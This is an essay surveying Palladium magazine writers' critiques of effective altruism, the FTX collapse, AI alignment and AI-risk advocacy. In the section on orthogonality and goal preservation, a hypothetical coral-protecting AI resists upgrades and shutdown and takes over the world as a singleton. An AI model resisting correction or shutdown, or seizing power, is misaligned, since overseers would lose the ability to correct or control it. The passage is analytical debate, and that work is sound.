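# Palladium Magazine's Criticism of Effective Altruism and the Rationalist Community

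## Palladium, its ties to the two movements, and the FTX collapse (2018 to early 2023)

Palladium is an American magazine about politics, history and institutions that began publishing in 2018. Several of its editors and writers had spent time among the people who built effective altruism and the rationalist community, two overlapping movements that devote much of their money and talent to the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The magazine's writers were at first sympathetic to these concerns. Since late 2022 some of them have criticised the movements over the fall of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, the hope of giving machines human values, and a campaign against AI that, in one writer's view, sped up the technology it was meant to slow. The writers disagree with one another on much of this, so their arguments are their own rather than the magazine's.

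### A magazine about governance

Palladium's editors describe it as a non-partisan publication on the future of governance and society. The American Governance Foundation, a nonprofit charity, publishes the magazine. Readers and philanthropic grants fund it, and it puts its articles online free and sends members a quarterly print edition. According to the foundation's tax filings, which Impala reproduces, the magazine was launched in 2018 "to report our research on governance".

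Wolf Tivy, a mechanical engineer by training, founded the magazine with Jonah Bennett, a friend from Vancouver. Tivy told the podcast host Will Jarvis, in *Governance Futurism with Wolf Tivy*, that he left engineering because the biggest problems no longer seemed to be engineering problems. People knew how to solve those, but something else was stopping them. He and his friends concluded that "we actually don't know what we're doing with running a civilization". They planned to work out better ideas of government, persuade whoever holds power, and build the institutions to match, which would make many other problems solvable. Tivy says America's core institutions have been neglected since the early 1970s, partly because the people at the top lost an older sense of responsibility for everyone else.

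Samo Burja, now editor-in-chief, holds a related view. His essay *Reform Is Driven by Rising Elites*, which Palladium published in August 2020, rests on the premise that the most powerful members of a society work in predictable ways. Burja also runs Bismarck Analysis, a research firm that handles the magazine's daily operations, and wrote "Great Founder Theory", which describes how exceptional people extend their influence by building organisations. Ben Landau-Taylor, a frequent contributor, is a senior researcher at the same firm and uses that theory to study how societies work, according to Futurati Podcast's *Ben Landau-Taylor on social technology, institutions, and the future*. All three believe that capable elites and working institutions decide a society's fate. They tend to ask who leads a movement, what its power rests on and whether it can achieve its aims.

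### Effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good, then funds and staffs them. Its early organisations included GiveWell, which evaluates charities; the Centre for Effective Altruism in Britain; and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. Its largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which draws on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Some members practise "earning to give", taking highly paid work to donate the proceeds. The news site Quartz reported that the movement had about 10,000 "inner-circle" members in September 2022, up from 100 in 2009.

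The rationalist community grew from the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and from the forum LessWrong. Its members set out to reason better and have increasingly turned to AI risk, which Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also works on. The two movements share many people. Lydia Laurenson's long report *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (July 2026) follows one of them, Nevin Freeman. Freeman was studying transport engineering because of climate change when an online article led him to LessWrong. He went on to a visiting fellowship at MIRI, then took a startup job and gave half his salary to people working on AI.

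Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its best-known advocate is the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of EA. Quartz explains that if you count everyone an action benefits, including people not yet born, a speculative danger such as rogue AI can outweigh cholera. To use invented numbers, if a trillion people might live in the future, an action that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation, far more than most health programmes can. Critics of longtermism usually deny either that possible people count as much as living ones or that anyone can estimate a one-in-a-million change in the odds of extinction.

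### The Leverage connection

Palladium's strongest link to these movements is Leverage Research, an institute that the philosopher Geoff Anders founded in 2011. Laurenson describes it as an early node of the EA movement. Its staff could work on nearly anything they thought would improve the world, and they spent much of their time on experimental psychology that Anders had devised. Jaan Tallinn, a software billionaire and early EA funder, gave the initial $100,000, and the investor Peter Thiel then gave several hundred thousand more. Burja joined in 2015 and set up what became the sociology department. Tivy and Bennett founded Palladium while working at Leverage. Laurenson places all three in the neoreactionary movement, an online right-wing current with some ties to rationalist circles.

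Professional fact-checkers checked Laurenson's report, though she counts several former employees as friends. David Morris, a much less friendly writer, agrees in *Crying Through the Walls* that Leverage was close to both movements and funded by the same billionaires. In *Leverage Research*, an anonymous critic of the institute, throwaway (2018), credits it with organising the EA Summits of 2013 and 2014, forerunners of effective altruism's main conference series. Landau-Taylor posted about the 2014 summit on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site.

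By 2018 the relationship had soured. The thread that the throwaway account started is full of complaints about secrecy and meagre results, and one commenter wrote the next year that most committed EAs he knew found Leverage "pretty sketchy". Another, Ozzie Gooen, replied that the dozen or so employees he had met seemed like typical EAs and rationalists. Anders dissolved most of the institute in 2019. Laurenson reports that many longtime EAs now keep their distance from Leverage, and that many of its former staff avoid EA. Palladium's critics therefore knew the people they were writing about, and some had belonged to a group those people had come to shun.

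### A friendly hearing for AI risk

Palladium was still open to worries about AI after these events. In July 2019, a month after Leverage broke up, Tivy interviewed Tallinn at length. His introduction to Palladium's *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’* (2019) sets out, in his own voice, a case for AI risk that a rationalist could have accepted in full. Tivy argues that humans dominate the planet because their intelligence is general and because they can pool it, and that machines might come to surpass them in both respects. People can switch off or reprogram a machine weaker than themselves, but a stronger one would have to be reliably benevolent before they lost control of it. Ensuring this is hard because almost any scheme for motivating a machine has some loophole, and building a dangerous general intelligence looks much easier. Because the technology is so interesting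 and so powerful, someone will probably build it, possibly this century.

Tallinn's best-known suggestion in the interview was that states should prepare to regulate computing power as they regulate nuclear materials, though he did not say they should start at once. He said governments would struggle to police algorithms, but large concentrations of chips are hard to hide, and satellites can observe the energy they use. His median estimate for human-level AI was in the 2040s, and he would not put the chance of it arriving within ten years below 1%.

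Tivy also argued that handling AI well would take philosophical, mathematical, engineering and political competence that he did not expect from existing institutions, so improving them was a necessary step towards solving the AI problem. Tallinn replied that this depended on the time left. With ten years to go, trying to bring governments up to speed was "pretty much hopeless", but with fifty or seventy, slow social reform could be very valuable. The sooner someone expects powerful AI, then, the less reason they have to invest in Palladium's programme.

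There were also small signs of impatience. Tivy mentioned people in the field who cringed at tactless safety advocates, and Tallinn conceded that AI safety had attracted "quite a few people" who endorsed its ideas without understanding them. But the tone was warm, and Tallinn returned the following June for Palladium's *Digital Salon with Jaan Tallinn* (2020). That November, Palladium ran an essay by Adam Salisbury arguing that modern civilisation had escaped catastrophe only by luck. In 2023, Tivy came to doubt that anyone could align an AI at all.

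### The fall of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was the most famous person ever to earn to give. According to Quartz, a conversation with MacAskill helped set him on a career in trading and then cryptocurrency. MacAskill later worked for Bankman-Fried's charitable ventures. Bankman-Fried founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, and then the exchange FTX. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) quotes a May 2022 blog post on the movement's finances, in which MacAskill wrote that Bankman-Fried had an estimated $24 billion and meant to give away essentially all of it. MacAskill also warned that crypto assets are volatile and hard to value.

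In November 2022 it emerged that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX itself had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX, with less than $1 billion in liquid assets against about $9 billion in liabilities, filed for bankruptcy. Quartz estimated that Bankman-Fried's fortune fell from $26 billion in the spring to $991 million in mid-November. He was later convicted of fraud, and Laurenson dates his imprisonment to 2024.

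### Burja's analysis

Burja responded within days, in *What the collapse of FTX means for effective altruism*. The piece first appeared in Bismarck Brief, the newsletter of Burja's firm (Razib Khan, *Samo Burja*), and is not in Palladium's listings. It reached the movement through the EA Forum, where peterhartree posted long excerpts on 17 November, called it the best analysis he had seen and agreed with nearly all of it (peterhartree, 2022, *Samo Burja*). Peterhartree had ties to the movement himself, having worked for 80,000 Hours and received about $60,000 from two senior FTX employees for a year of independent study.

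Burja begins by arguing that EA's power rests on its moral authority and its intellectual legitimacy. People join for the career, the network and the influence, he writes. Under the movement's "totalizing ideology", members can intervene in elections, technology or anything else if they can justify it as altruism. But other people put up with this only while they accept that EA is better than its rivals at turning time and money into saved and improved lives. Burja had defined intellectual legitimacy in an earlier essay series, which a commenter, Sarah Levin, quoted under peterhartree's post. An idea has intellectual legitimacy, whether or not it is true, to the extent that it is "recognized by society as respectable and reasonable". Few people need to believe it, so long as there is a general impression that powerful people and institutions tolerate or endorse it.

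Burja argues that Bankman-Fried and the movement gave each other this kind of standing. EA gave Bankman-Fried admiring press, useful allies such as MacAskill and a noble reason for getting rich. In return, he gave EA a presence in Washington and the glamour of financial success, which draws ambitious recruits. He donated $39.8 million to Democrats in 2022, more than any other individual except George Soros. Bankman-Fried had briefly been director of development at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and friends in the movement supplied the capital and the Japanese contacts for Alameda's first trades, which exploited a gap in the price of Bitcoin. "Everything was EA to start with," said Nishad Singh, FTX's director of engineering. In Burja's view, this exchange made EA much like older philanthropies, and as willing to launder a reputation as a university that takes money from Philip Morris.

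The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making arm, had committed more than $160 million in 2022. Its staff resigned on 10 November, saying that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of those grants. Yet Burja reckoned that even if every job and project that depended on FTX vanished, the movement would be no poorer than it had been in 2019, and that its institutions were "in little danger of collapse". He expected the scandal to fade from the news within months, but to do lasting damage among "careful observers" and "live players", his term for people able to act in new ways instead of following a script. He thought these people, though few, had disproportionate influence and would stop taking EA's moral claims at face value.

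Finally, Burja argues that whether Bankman-Fried sincerely believed in EA is "ultimately moot", because his career was compatible with sincere belief. Someone who expects a catastrophe from AI or a pandemic within a few years has a reason to make money as fast as possible. For example, a hypothetical trader with $10 billion who accepts a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of losing everything raises the expected total to $10.2 billion. The bet is mad for someone who wants to live comfortably, but it is an improvement for a donor who thinks every extra dollar does equal good. Such a donor also has no reason to wait for safer profits if they would arrive after the disaster. This reasoning supports reckless trading with one's own money, but justifying fraud also requires deciding that the harm to customers is worth it. Burja claims that EA, like most ideologies, makes that kind of excuse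 easy. He offers no evidence that Bankman-Fried reasoned this way, and writes only that such beliefs "might well have been in part responsible".

### The replies

AndrewDoris, the first to object at length on peterhartree's thread, found "moral authority" and "intellectual legitimacy" too vague to argue with, and said that if they only meant public perception, the scandal was obviously bad publicity. Levin's quotation answers half of this objection by showing that intellectual legitimacy has a definition. The term does concern perception, but on Burja's theory a movement's power consists of perception, so losing legitimacy is more than an embarrassment. He leaves "moral authority" undefined, and he also slips from perception to fact when he writes that Bankman-Fried "demonstrated the opposite" of EA's claim to use resources well.

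Doris's other objection addresses that error. He pointed out that a scandal involving a Democratic politician is not evidence about abortion or gun control, and a donor's fraud is not evidence about whether the charities he funded were effective. This is a sound defence of EA's methods for comparing charities, and Burja did not identify a badly chosen grant. But it covers less than Doris supposed, because EA also advises people on their careers, and the decision to earn to give came from that advice. FTX's money had also paid for what Burja calls a "profusion" of professional organisers, whose jobs depended on one volatile fortune. These were decisions about how to allocate time and people, which EA claims to be good at, and some turned out badly. Doris himself allowed that the affair might reflect too little scrutiny of how the community raised its money.

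Greg_Colbourn disputed the motive. He thought megalomania and pride were more likely causes than fear of AI, and noted that Bankman-Fried's conduct "went far beyond 'high-risk' into outright criminality". If fear of AI had played a part, he added, it went against everything Yudkowsky had said. Another commenter, Sharmake, linked to an essay from April 2022, seven months before the collapse, in which Yudkowsky had warned against this type of thinking. The essay clears Yudkowsky of having encouraged it, but others in the movement may still have been tempted, and one reason to publish such a warning is that readers might need it. In *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill recalled having thought it unlikely that people would misuse EA ideas in harmful ways, and conceded, "I was probably wrong."

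Colbourn also wrote that if dangerous AI was near, the crisis had probably raised the risk of extinction by damaging the reputation of EA and longtermism. This supports Burja's premise that the movement's ability to act depends on its standing.

The forecast that EA's institutions would survive was correct. Laurenson wrote in 2026 that EA philanthropies control many millions of dollars and that EA philosophy is "extraordinarily influential" in AI. This outcome fits poorly with the rest of the analysis. If the movement's power had rested on its standing, and that standing had been seriously damaged, its influence should have shrunk. Perhaps the careful observers minded less than Burja expected. Or perhaps EA's influence in AI came from other sources, such as Open Philanthropy's money and a supply of people who had studied the subject before it was fashionable. The second explanation seems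 likelier, and would mean that Burja gave too much weight to prestige.

### What Palladium printed

Palladium said little about the collapse at first. No title in its listings for November and December 2022 concerns FTX, EA or longtermism. Burja's contribution that December was an interview with the Slovenian music group Laibach. The magazine's ties to Leverage were still visible, because Anders had published an essay in it on trust in science on 10 October. Palladium's listings from late February to mid-May 2023 contain nothing on FTX either, and Landau-Taylor's remarks on the affair came only in 2025.

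Palladium came closest to commenting in an essay about another donor, Brian Balkus's *Bill Gates Has Perfected Managerial Philanthropy*, published on 3 March 2023. Balkus argued that Gates had used his foundation to win prestige and secure the goals of an elite consensus, but lacked the strategic independence to act against that consensus's worst ideas. The complaint fits with Burja's essay *Science Needs Sovereigns*, published in Palladium the previous October, which holds that powerful individuals are the best allies of "crazy new ideas". Taken with the FTX analysis, Balkus's complaint implies that a movement that depends on its reputation will be hurt by reaching unpopular conclusions. Tallinn is a counterexample. He had been funding work on AI risk for years when, by his own account in the 2019 interview, well-known researchers still dismissed it.

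Palladium's writers said almost nothing about longtermism as an ethical theory in these years. Tallinn observed in passing that "almost nobody thinks long-term", with the possible exception of China, and Salisbury wrote about catastrophes without asking what the living owe to the unborn. Burja's excerpts do not use the word "longtermism". He complained about what people will excuse when they think disaster is close, and people can believe that without giving any weight to future generations.

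## Whether AI can or should be aligned: the essays of 2023

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values its makers intend. Between August and December 2023, Palladium published four essays on whether people can do this, whether they should, and whether the question deserves the attention it gets. The magazine then collected them in a winter print issue, *Silicon Nemesis* (2023). Wolf Tivy wrote two of them. Ash Milton, a contributing editor, and Miya Perry, a psychology researcher and executive coach, wrote the others. The essays contradict one another on basic points, and Tivy's own two do not fully agree with each other.

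### Tivy's case for extinction

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* (Tivy, 2023) starts from the conjecture, which computer scientist John McCarthy put to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Tivy defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that forms its own view of the world, plans for its own goals and can defend itself against anyone who tries to stop it. He thought ChatGPT was not much closer to this than a garden rake.

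His evidence for the conjecture is indirect. Humans show that general intelligence exists, and science has mastered many things that once seemed mysterious. Some formal definitions of intelligence can't be computed exactly, but Tivy argues that good approximations would be enough and that human intelligence is itself approximate. He also thinks engineers are nearly ready. By some estimates, anyone can now buy as much computing power as a brain has. The key ideas are still missing and might arrive tomorrow or in 20 years, so he considers forecasts of dates poorly grounded.

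The rest of the argument develops Tivy's 2019 point that humans dominate through general intelligence and could lose control of a stronger machine. AGI could run mines and factories without people, and the profits would tempt owners to let it. Humans would keep only roles such as ownership and taxation, and would need some way to hold on to them. They might try to keep power over the machines, but Tivy likens this to relying on mercenaries, who eventually notice that they hold the decisive force. The alternative is alignment, which means making the machines want what is good for people. Engineers could not achieve this by their usual trial and error, since one failure might be final, and the task gets harder as machines grow cleverer and find more unforeseen ways to satisfy their goals. Tivy concludes that the choice is between replacing humanity and stopping AGI.

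A rationalist could accept nearly all of this. The weakest step in Tivy's argument is from losing power to dying out. He says that classes without power always disappear over time, but deposed aristocrats often lose their privileges and keep their lives, partly because their successors need the same food and air. Machines would need neither, and Tivy's prediction of extinction depends heavily on his remark that an automated industry could pollute without limit as long as its factories kept working.

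### Milton's doubts about the hype

A week earlier, Milton had taken a very different view in Palladium's *You Can’t Trust the AI Hype* (2023). Milton calls the technology industry an "epistemic cartel" because its members raise the value of their own work by spreading the belief that all important problems are engineering problems. AI companies also have a reason to hide human labour, since buyers expect "real" AI to work without people. Google's Duplex, which made phone calls for its users, needed human help with 40% of calls a year after launch (nearer 36%, by Milton's component figures). Scale AI hired about 240,000 data labellers through an agency with a separate brand. Up to 40% of European "AI companies" used no machine learning at all. Investors who treat the resulting share prices as information then put their money in the wrong places.

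Milton places the people who fear AI in the same culture as the people who sell it, and counts Yudkowsky's call to halt AI development, with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary, among Silicon Valley's philosophies. In Milton's view, even AI's fiercest opponents there accept that minds are mechanical and that machines may take over within a lifetime, and whether this ends in utopia or extinction is "a matter of taste".

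This is a good reason to distrust a sales pitch. But a belief can be both profitable and true, and Milton never argues against McCarthy's conjecture. The essay's boldest claim is that nothing in deep learning had "even a theoretical pathway" to changing the basic norms of society. A week later, Tivy described such a pathway, in which machines staff and defend their own industry. Milton's estimate of the tools also now looks too low. By October 2026, Palladium was running an essay on how to measure the growing capabilities of multi-agent systems. The prediction that bureaucracies will keep trying to expand may hold up better, and Tivy came to expect similar behavior from machines.

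### Orthogonality, goal preservation and the singleton

The fear that Tivy shares with the rationalists draws on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any intelligence could pursue almost any goal. A practical consequence is that superintelligence does not imply benevolence, as Joshua Fox argued in a talk summarised in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010). Some benevolence comes from other people's ability to watch, punish and reward us, and we may be unable to do any of that to a superintelligence.

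Suppose engineers tell an AI to protect the world's coral reefs, and it can rewrite its own program. It considers an upgrade that would make it much cleverer but indifferent to coral. It judges the upgrade by its present goal, foresees that reefs would die, and refuses. It has the same reason to resist if its makers try to install the upgrade or switch it off. An AI that wanted banknotes would protect that goal in the same way. If the reef AI grew powerful enough, it might take over the world to keep anyone from harming the coral. It would then be what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

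Tivy replies in Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) that no agent could carry this through. One of his reasons is mathematical. Suppose the AI tries to prove that a harmless-looking upgrade really is harmless. The new version will act only on what it can prove, so the old version must show that whatever the new one proves is true. Löb's theorem states that if the AI's system of reasoning can prove □P → P, where □P means "the system can prove P", then it can already prove P. An AI that could prove □P → P for every P could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. It can fully vouch only for successors that reason in a weaker system, so each rewrite would weaken its reasoning. Tivy reports that Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, spent twenty years looking for agents with provably stable goals and gave up.

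Next, the AI makes two copies of itself, one for the Pacific and one for the Atlantic. Both want to save coral, but one plans to cool the water and the other to breed hardier species, and both need the same ships. Tivy thinks such factions cooperate only against an outside enemy, which a singleton doesn't have. Rationalists had hoped that agents able to read each other's code could each prove that the other would cooperate. Tivy says this runs into the same trouble with self-reference, but in the simplest case Löb's theorem helps. Suppose each copy cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will, and let P mean "both cooperate". If P is provable, each copy finds the proof and cooperates, so their proof system can prove □P → P, which says that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P, and both copies cooperate. This argument covers only a single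 yes-or-no choice by two simple programs, and dividing up a fleet every year for centuries is a much harder problem.

The goal may also stop making sense. Once the AI has filled the sea with engineered organisms, it must decide whether they count as a reef, but the word "reef" in its instructions comes from a world the AI has since changed. Tivy calls this ontological instability. His example is American liberty, a clear idea in the 18th century that he thinks has become ambiguous or even harmful because of its own success.

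These arguments are stronger against Yudkowsky than against Bostrom. Splice Today's *A Future World Order* explains that Bostrom's singleton could be a democracy with competing factions. Tivy argues against a single agent with unchanging values. Internal politics would undermine such an agent, but a singleton in Bostrom's broader sense could survive it unless the factions went to war. Tivy expects that they would, but the world has never had a government without rivals, so his prediction is untested.

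According to Tivy, Yudkowsky knew that stable goals were hard to achieve and hoped to design an agent that had them. Tivy thinks no such design is possible, but Löb's theorem rules out only a certain kind of guarantee. An agent can act on strong evidence without a proof, and Tivy had made a similar point in August, when he said that intelligence needs only good approximations. If the reef AI had a one-in-a-million chance of losing its goal at each rewrite, it would have a 99% chance of keeping the goal through 10,000 rewrites and almost no chance of keeping it through ten million. If the chance of losing the goal fell quickly enough as the AI improved, the AI might keep it indefinitely. Tivy has good reason to doubt that any agent's values will last forever, but he has not shown that they must fail soon.

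### Whether unstable goals make AI safer

An AI can be dangerous without keeping its goals forever. If the reef AI decides that human industry is killing the coral, it only has to hold that view long enough to destroy the industry and everyone who depends on it. Tivy agrees, writing that "If AGI works, it will cause human extinction." His argument also rules out one remedy, because a friendly AI that guarded humanity against other AIs would drift or split like any other. Unstable goals therefore probably make AI more dangerous for people alive today.

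Tivy concludes that the orthogonality thesis is false, but he defines it as the claim that intelligence could *stably* serve any values. The usual version does not require stability. If goals drift towards whatever helps an agent survive, nobody can count on them drifting towards kindness, as Fox argued.

The argument does lessen the fear that a worthless goal could rule the reachable universe permanently. Tivy expects life after humans to go on competing and changing, with war, death and politics as well as philosophy and friendship. He thinks even sex might survive, because mixing one's design with another successful agent's is more likely to succeed than random mutation. That would matter a great deal to longtermists if these successors had lives worth caring about. Tivy believes they would, on religious grounds. He says Yudkowsky regards human goodness as a lucky accident of evolution,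 whereas he himself believes the process that made us is good and can be trusted with what comes next. But the same process made smallpox, and competition selects for survival whether or not the survivors are good. Tivy concedes that only a leap of faith can settle the matter.

Rationalists and effective altruists do not appear to have answered Milton's essay or either of Tivy's directly, but some published positions bear on the dispute. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, also expects many AIs rather than one, because returns to intelligence diminish, hardware is slow to scale and competitors stay close together. He describes a stable distribution of power among them, whereas Tivy foresees war. He also argues that a single dominant AI would have to be aligned perfectly at the first attempt, which suggests that a world of rival AIs might leave room for some mistakes. Whether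 such a world would protect people depends on whether they still had anything the AIs needed, and Tivy's August essay gives reasons to think they would not.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want a worldwide, indefinite ban on frontier AI research, although according to the magazine Arc, they think benevolent superintelligence may be feasible some day. Tivy thinks it never will be, but he would only slow the growth of computing power and make AI systems more careful, so that whatever replaces humanity carries on more of its legacy.

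### Perry's objection to benevolent AI

In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, Perry (2023) asks whether anyone should want an aligned superintelligence. Perry argues that anyone who asks how to make AI benevolent has already handed it moral decisions that people could keep for themselves. The project of making AI benevolent also assumes that researchers can find and write down "human values". After ten years of watching people introspect, Perry thinks that the values they can name are products of experience, culture and "not a little trauma". Perry also thinks that anyone who claims to know their own values fully will be surprised by their own behaviour in a new enough setting. For example, someone who seeks out harsh friends as a substitute for winning a parent's love might tell a researcher that they value safety and protection. A machine that served those stated values could keep the person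 trapped.

Perry also believes that the wish for a final answer comes from a fear that humans are too stupid or evil to decide their own fate, and that projects built on this fear reduce people's agency, their ability to think of new possibilities and act on them. Perry's alternative is a chatbot diary. In one example, Jimmy comes home miserable, and the program asks what happened, when he has felt this way before and what those occasions had in common. He eventually recognizes "I'm not worth people's time" as a habit of thought rather than a fact. The program needs no theory of human values because it only asks questions and stores the answers.

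*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) similarly claims that human morality is plural and depends on context and history, so a universally moral AI is an ill-defined idea. But it draws a more alarming conclusion, that AGI would amplify human contradictions and remove the delays that have so far kept them from causing collapse. Tivy also denies that values stay fixed, and infers that alignment is hopeless. Perry considers alignment unnecessary, since the AI need not be an agent. Tivy and Perry disagree most sharply on this point, because Tivy regards autonomous agents as the goal of the whole field and expects profit to draw people towards them.

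Perry's essay did receive a direct reply on LessWrong, where the user the gears to ascension (2023), in *"Benevolent [ie, Ruler] AI is a bad idea" and a suggested alternative*, linked to it and remarked that, despite its title, it described quite well how a good benevolent AI should work. Another user, Viliam, noted that people were already giving GPT agency by running it in a loop and having it plan its own next steps. Someone will build agents unless others prevent it, so declining to build one yourself does not remove the danger. Viliam added that MIRI worked on alignment because it was hard, and that a benevolent AI could stop murder and torture but otherwise leave people free. A commercial version of Jimmy's diary, however, might report his weaknesses to the company that sold it.

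Viliam's point about other builders is the best objection to Perry, whose only answer is that fear of an arms race helps to cause one. The thread also includes a good argument on Perry's side. When mako yass suggested that a truly benevolent ruler would hand power back at once, the user "the gears to ascension" replied that most attempts to build such a ruler would produce one that only seemed benevolent, and that it would be safer never to design a ruler at all.

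### Tivy's later view

Tivy's position changed somewhat between his two essays. In August he called the AI industry's course a "controllable factor" and asked readers whether they wanted to stop it. In December he wrote that humans will become obsolete eventually and that a permanent ban would be a mistake. He also wrote that the only valid motive for building real AI is the love a parent has for a child, and noted that his own children are human.

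In November, between the two, Palladium published Tivy's essay "Make Yourself Human Again". It also held the AI Conclave with the company Wild Studios, a month-long residential campus in Spain for studying "the biggest questions" (Palladium's *Why are we hosting the AI Conclave?* (2023)). Tivy developed the essay's theme in a talk the next spring, *Make Yourself Human Again* (2024). He said he had once belonged to the safety camp, and rejected both its hopes and the accelerationism of the philosopher Nick Land, who holds that machine civilisation will replace ours whatever we do. Tivy argued that even if God wants that outcome, it does not follow that anyone should work for it. He told his audience to stop worrying about AI and develop their own agency, since their doom was beyond their control. The advice may be good for morale, but in giving it Tivy abandoned the political choice he had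 put to readers eight months before.

He was still working on these questions in November 2026, when Palladium released a 97-minute video of his lecture "The Xenohumanist Hypothesis". The title recalls *The Posthumanist Hypothesis*, a 2020 Palladium podcast in which he and Milton discussed humanity as "a hypothesis for life". *God Hates Singletons* had extended this idea to all living things, machines included, describing them as guesses about what will work that reality proves right or wrong.

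## The 2025 argument that AI risk advocacy backfired

Palladium's 2023 essays were about whether anyone could or should align an AI. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), which the magazine published on 31 January 2025, leaves those questions open and turns to politics. Landau-Taylor argues that the people campaigning to prevent extinction by AI would fail even if all their technical beliefs were true. In his view, they sped up AI development in the 2010s by convincing software entrepreneurs that AI would be supremely powerful, and were about to do so again by convincing governments.

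The technical beliefs are that people can build superintelligence with present methods, that it would be nearly all-powerful and hostile by default, that a very difficult engineering effort could align it, and that chatbots are a big step towards it. Landau-Taylor rates these from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven" and does not argue for his ratings. He calls the people who hold these beliefs "AI Doomers" and apologises for the rudeness. He explains that they first called their cause "AI safety" and then "AI alignment", but people with smaller worries, such as biased chatbots, took over both names.

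Landau-Taylor was a member of LessWrong from 2012 to about 2016. Ben Pace shared the essay there, in a thread also titled *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), and called it the "best sociological account" he had seen of the past decade's work on extinction risk from AI. But he strongly disagreed with many parts of it, and later expanded his introduction so that readers would not mistake his praise for agreement.

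### Dating superintelligence

Landau-Taylor first objects that AI risk advocates predict superintelligence within five or ten years without a sound forecasting method. He says they mostly cite the intuitions of technologists who agree with them, and that such intuitions have not predicted past breakthroughs. He argues that stating the forecast as a probability distribution does not help, because the distribution also needs reasons behind it. He exempts the movement's leading thinkers, including Yudkowsky, who has spoken against naming dates, and compares the more confident followers to early Christians awaiting the Second Coming.

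One reader on Pace's thread replied that it makes sense to build defences against asteroids without knowing that one will hit next year. Landau-Taylor partly agrees, since he thinks the danger is plausible enough to justify technical research and wants better institutions in case AI comes soon. But he also writes that he is not especially worried, because he sees no reason to expect superintelligence in the present cycle of institutional growth and decay rather than the next one, or the twentieth. Not knowing which cycle it will arrive in does not support that conclusion. Even giving each of twenty cycles an equal chance is a forecast, and it would put 5% on this one.

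### What delay would buy

Most advocates want to slow AI down to "buy time", which Landau-Taylor takes to mean time for society, and the United States above all, to become more competent. But he thinks American government is getting worse, so a delay of five or ten years would leave the problem to less capable people. Eisenhower's administration would have handled a world-changing technology better than Obama's, he writes, and Obama's better than Biden's. If he came to believe that superintelligence was coming in this cycle, he would want it sooner. This is consistent with his view that it is not coming soon, because he is describing what he would want if he were wrong about the date, but one commenter called it inconsistent and "nakedly accelerationist".

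A more damaging reply was that Landau-Taylor had mistaken the motive. A commenter wrote that most people who talk about buying time want it for technical alignment research, which accumulates, whereas institutions can get worse as well as better. This also weakens his argument that a delay of unknown timing could land in a less competent period as easily as in a more competent one. Although competence rises and falls, five extra years of research are a gain whenever they start.

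An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh the two effects. Suppose a good outcome requires both researchers who know how to align a superintelligence and companies and governments competent enough to use that knowledge. In 2027, there is a 20% chance that the research is ready and a 50% chance that institutions would use it properly, so the chance of a good outcome is 10%. By 2032, institutions have declined, and the chance that they would use the research properly is 40%. The delay has helped only if the chance that the research is ready has risen above 25%, because 25% of 40% is again 10%. If it has reached 30%, the chance of a good outcome is 12%. If it has reached only 22%, the chance is 8.8%, and it would have been better to go ahead in 2027.

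More generally, if *r* is the research figure and *g* is the institutional one, delay helps when *r*₂₀₃₂ / *r*₂₀₂₇ is greater than *g*₂₀₂₇ / *g*₂₀₃₂, which is 1.25 here. A field that has barely begun can easily exceed that, since going from 4% to 6% is a ratio of 1.5, but a nearly finished field can't, since going from 80% to 90% is a ratio of only 1.125. So delay makes most sense to people who think alignment research is at an early stage but progressing, as many of the advocates do.

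Some commenters doubt that alignment research is progressing. One, who works for Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, did not think the past ten years of theoretical work amounted to a tenth of what was needed, and guessed that even a century in favourable conditions would give about a 25% chance of success. Spread evenly, that is 1.25 percentage points every five years. If research starts with a 1% chance of success and institutions decline as before, delay raises the chance of a good outcome only from 0.5% to 0.9%. Another commenter was more hopeful because the field is so small, and estimated that less money has gone into it in 20 years than the physics laboratory CERN spends in one, about €1.2 billion. However, a pause would hold back the advanced models that some alignment research needs for experiments.

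Landau-Taylor claims that nobody apart from Yudkowsky can name a mechanism by which going slower would lead to more care. Research is one, and a commenter on the EA Forum's thread about the essay, who accepted much of the criticism, suggested another. They expected dangerous AI to cause smaller disasters before a fatal one, and thought slower development would leave time to respond and fix mistakes.

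He makes an exception for Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI until biotechnology has produced people clever enough to build it safely. Landau-Taylor finds this plan wildly impractical but says it would at least help if it could happen. On very optimistic assumptions, he estimates that inventing the technology would take 25 years and that the enhanced children would need another 25 to grow up and start work. He thinks the ban would more likely have to last a century or several. A commenter who respects him offered to bet against "several centuries" and asked how Landau-Taylor could arrive at that figure when he says in the same passage that there is no firm ground for predicting breakthroughs.

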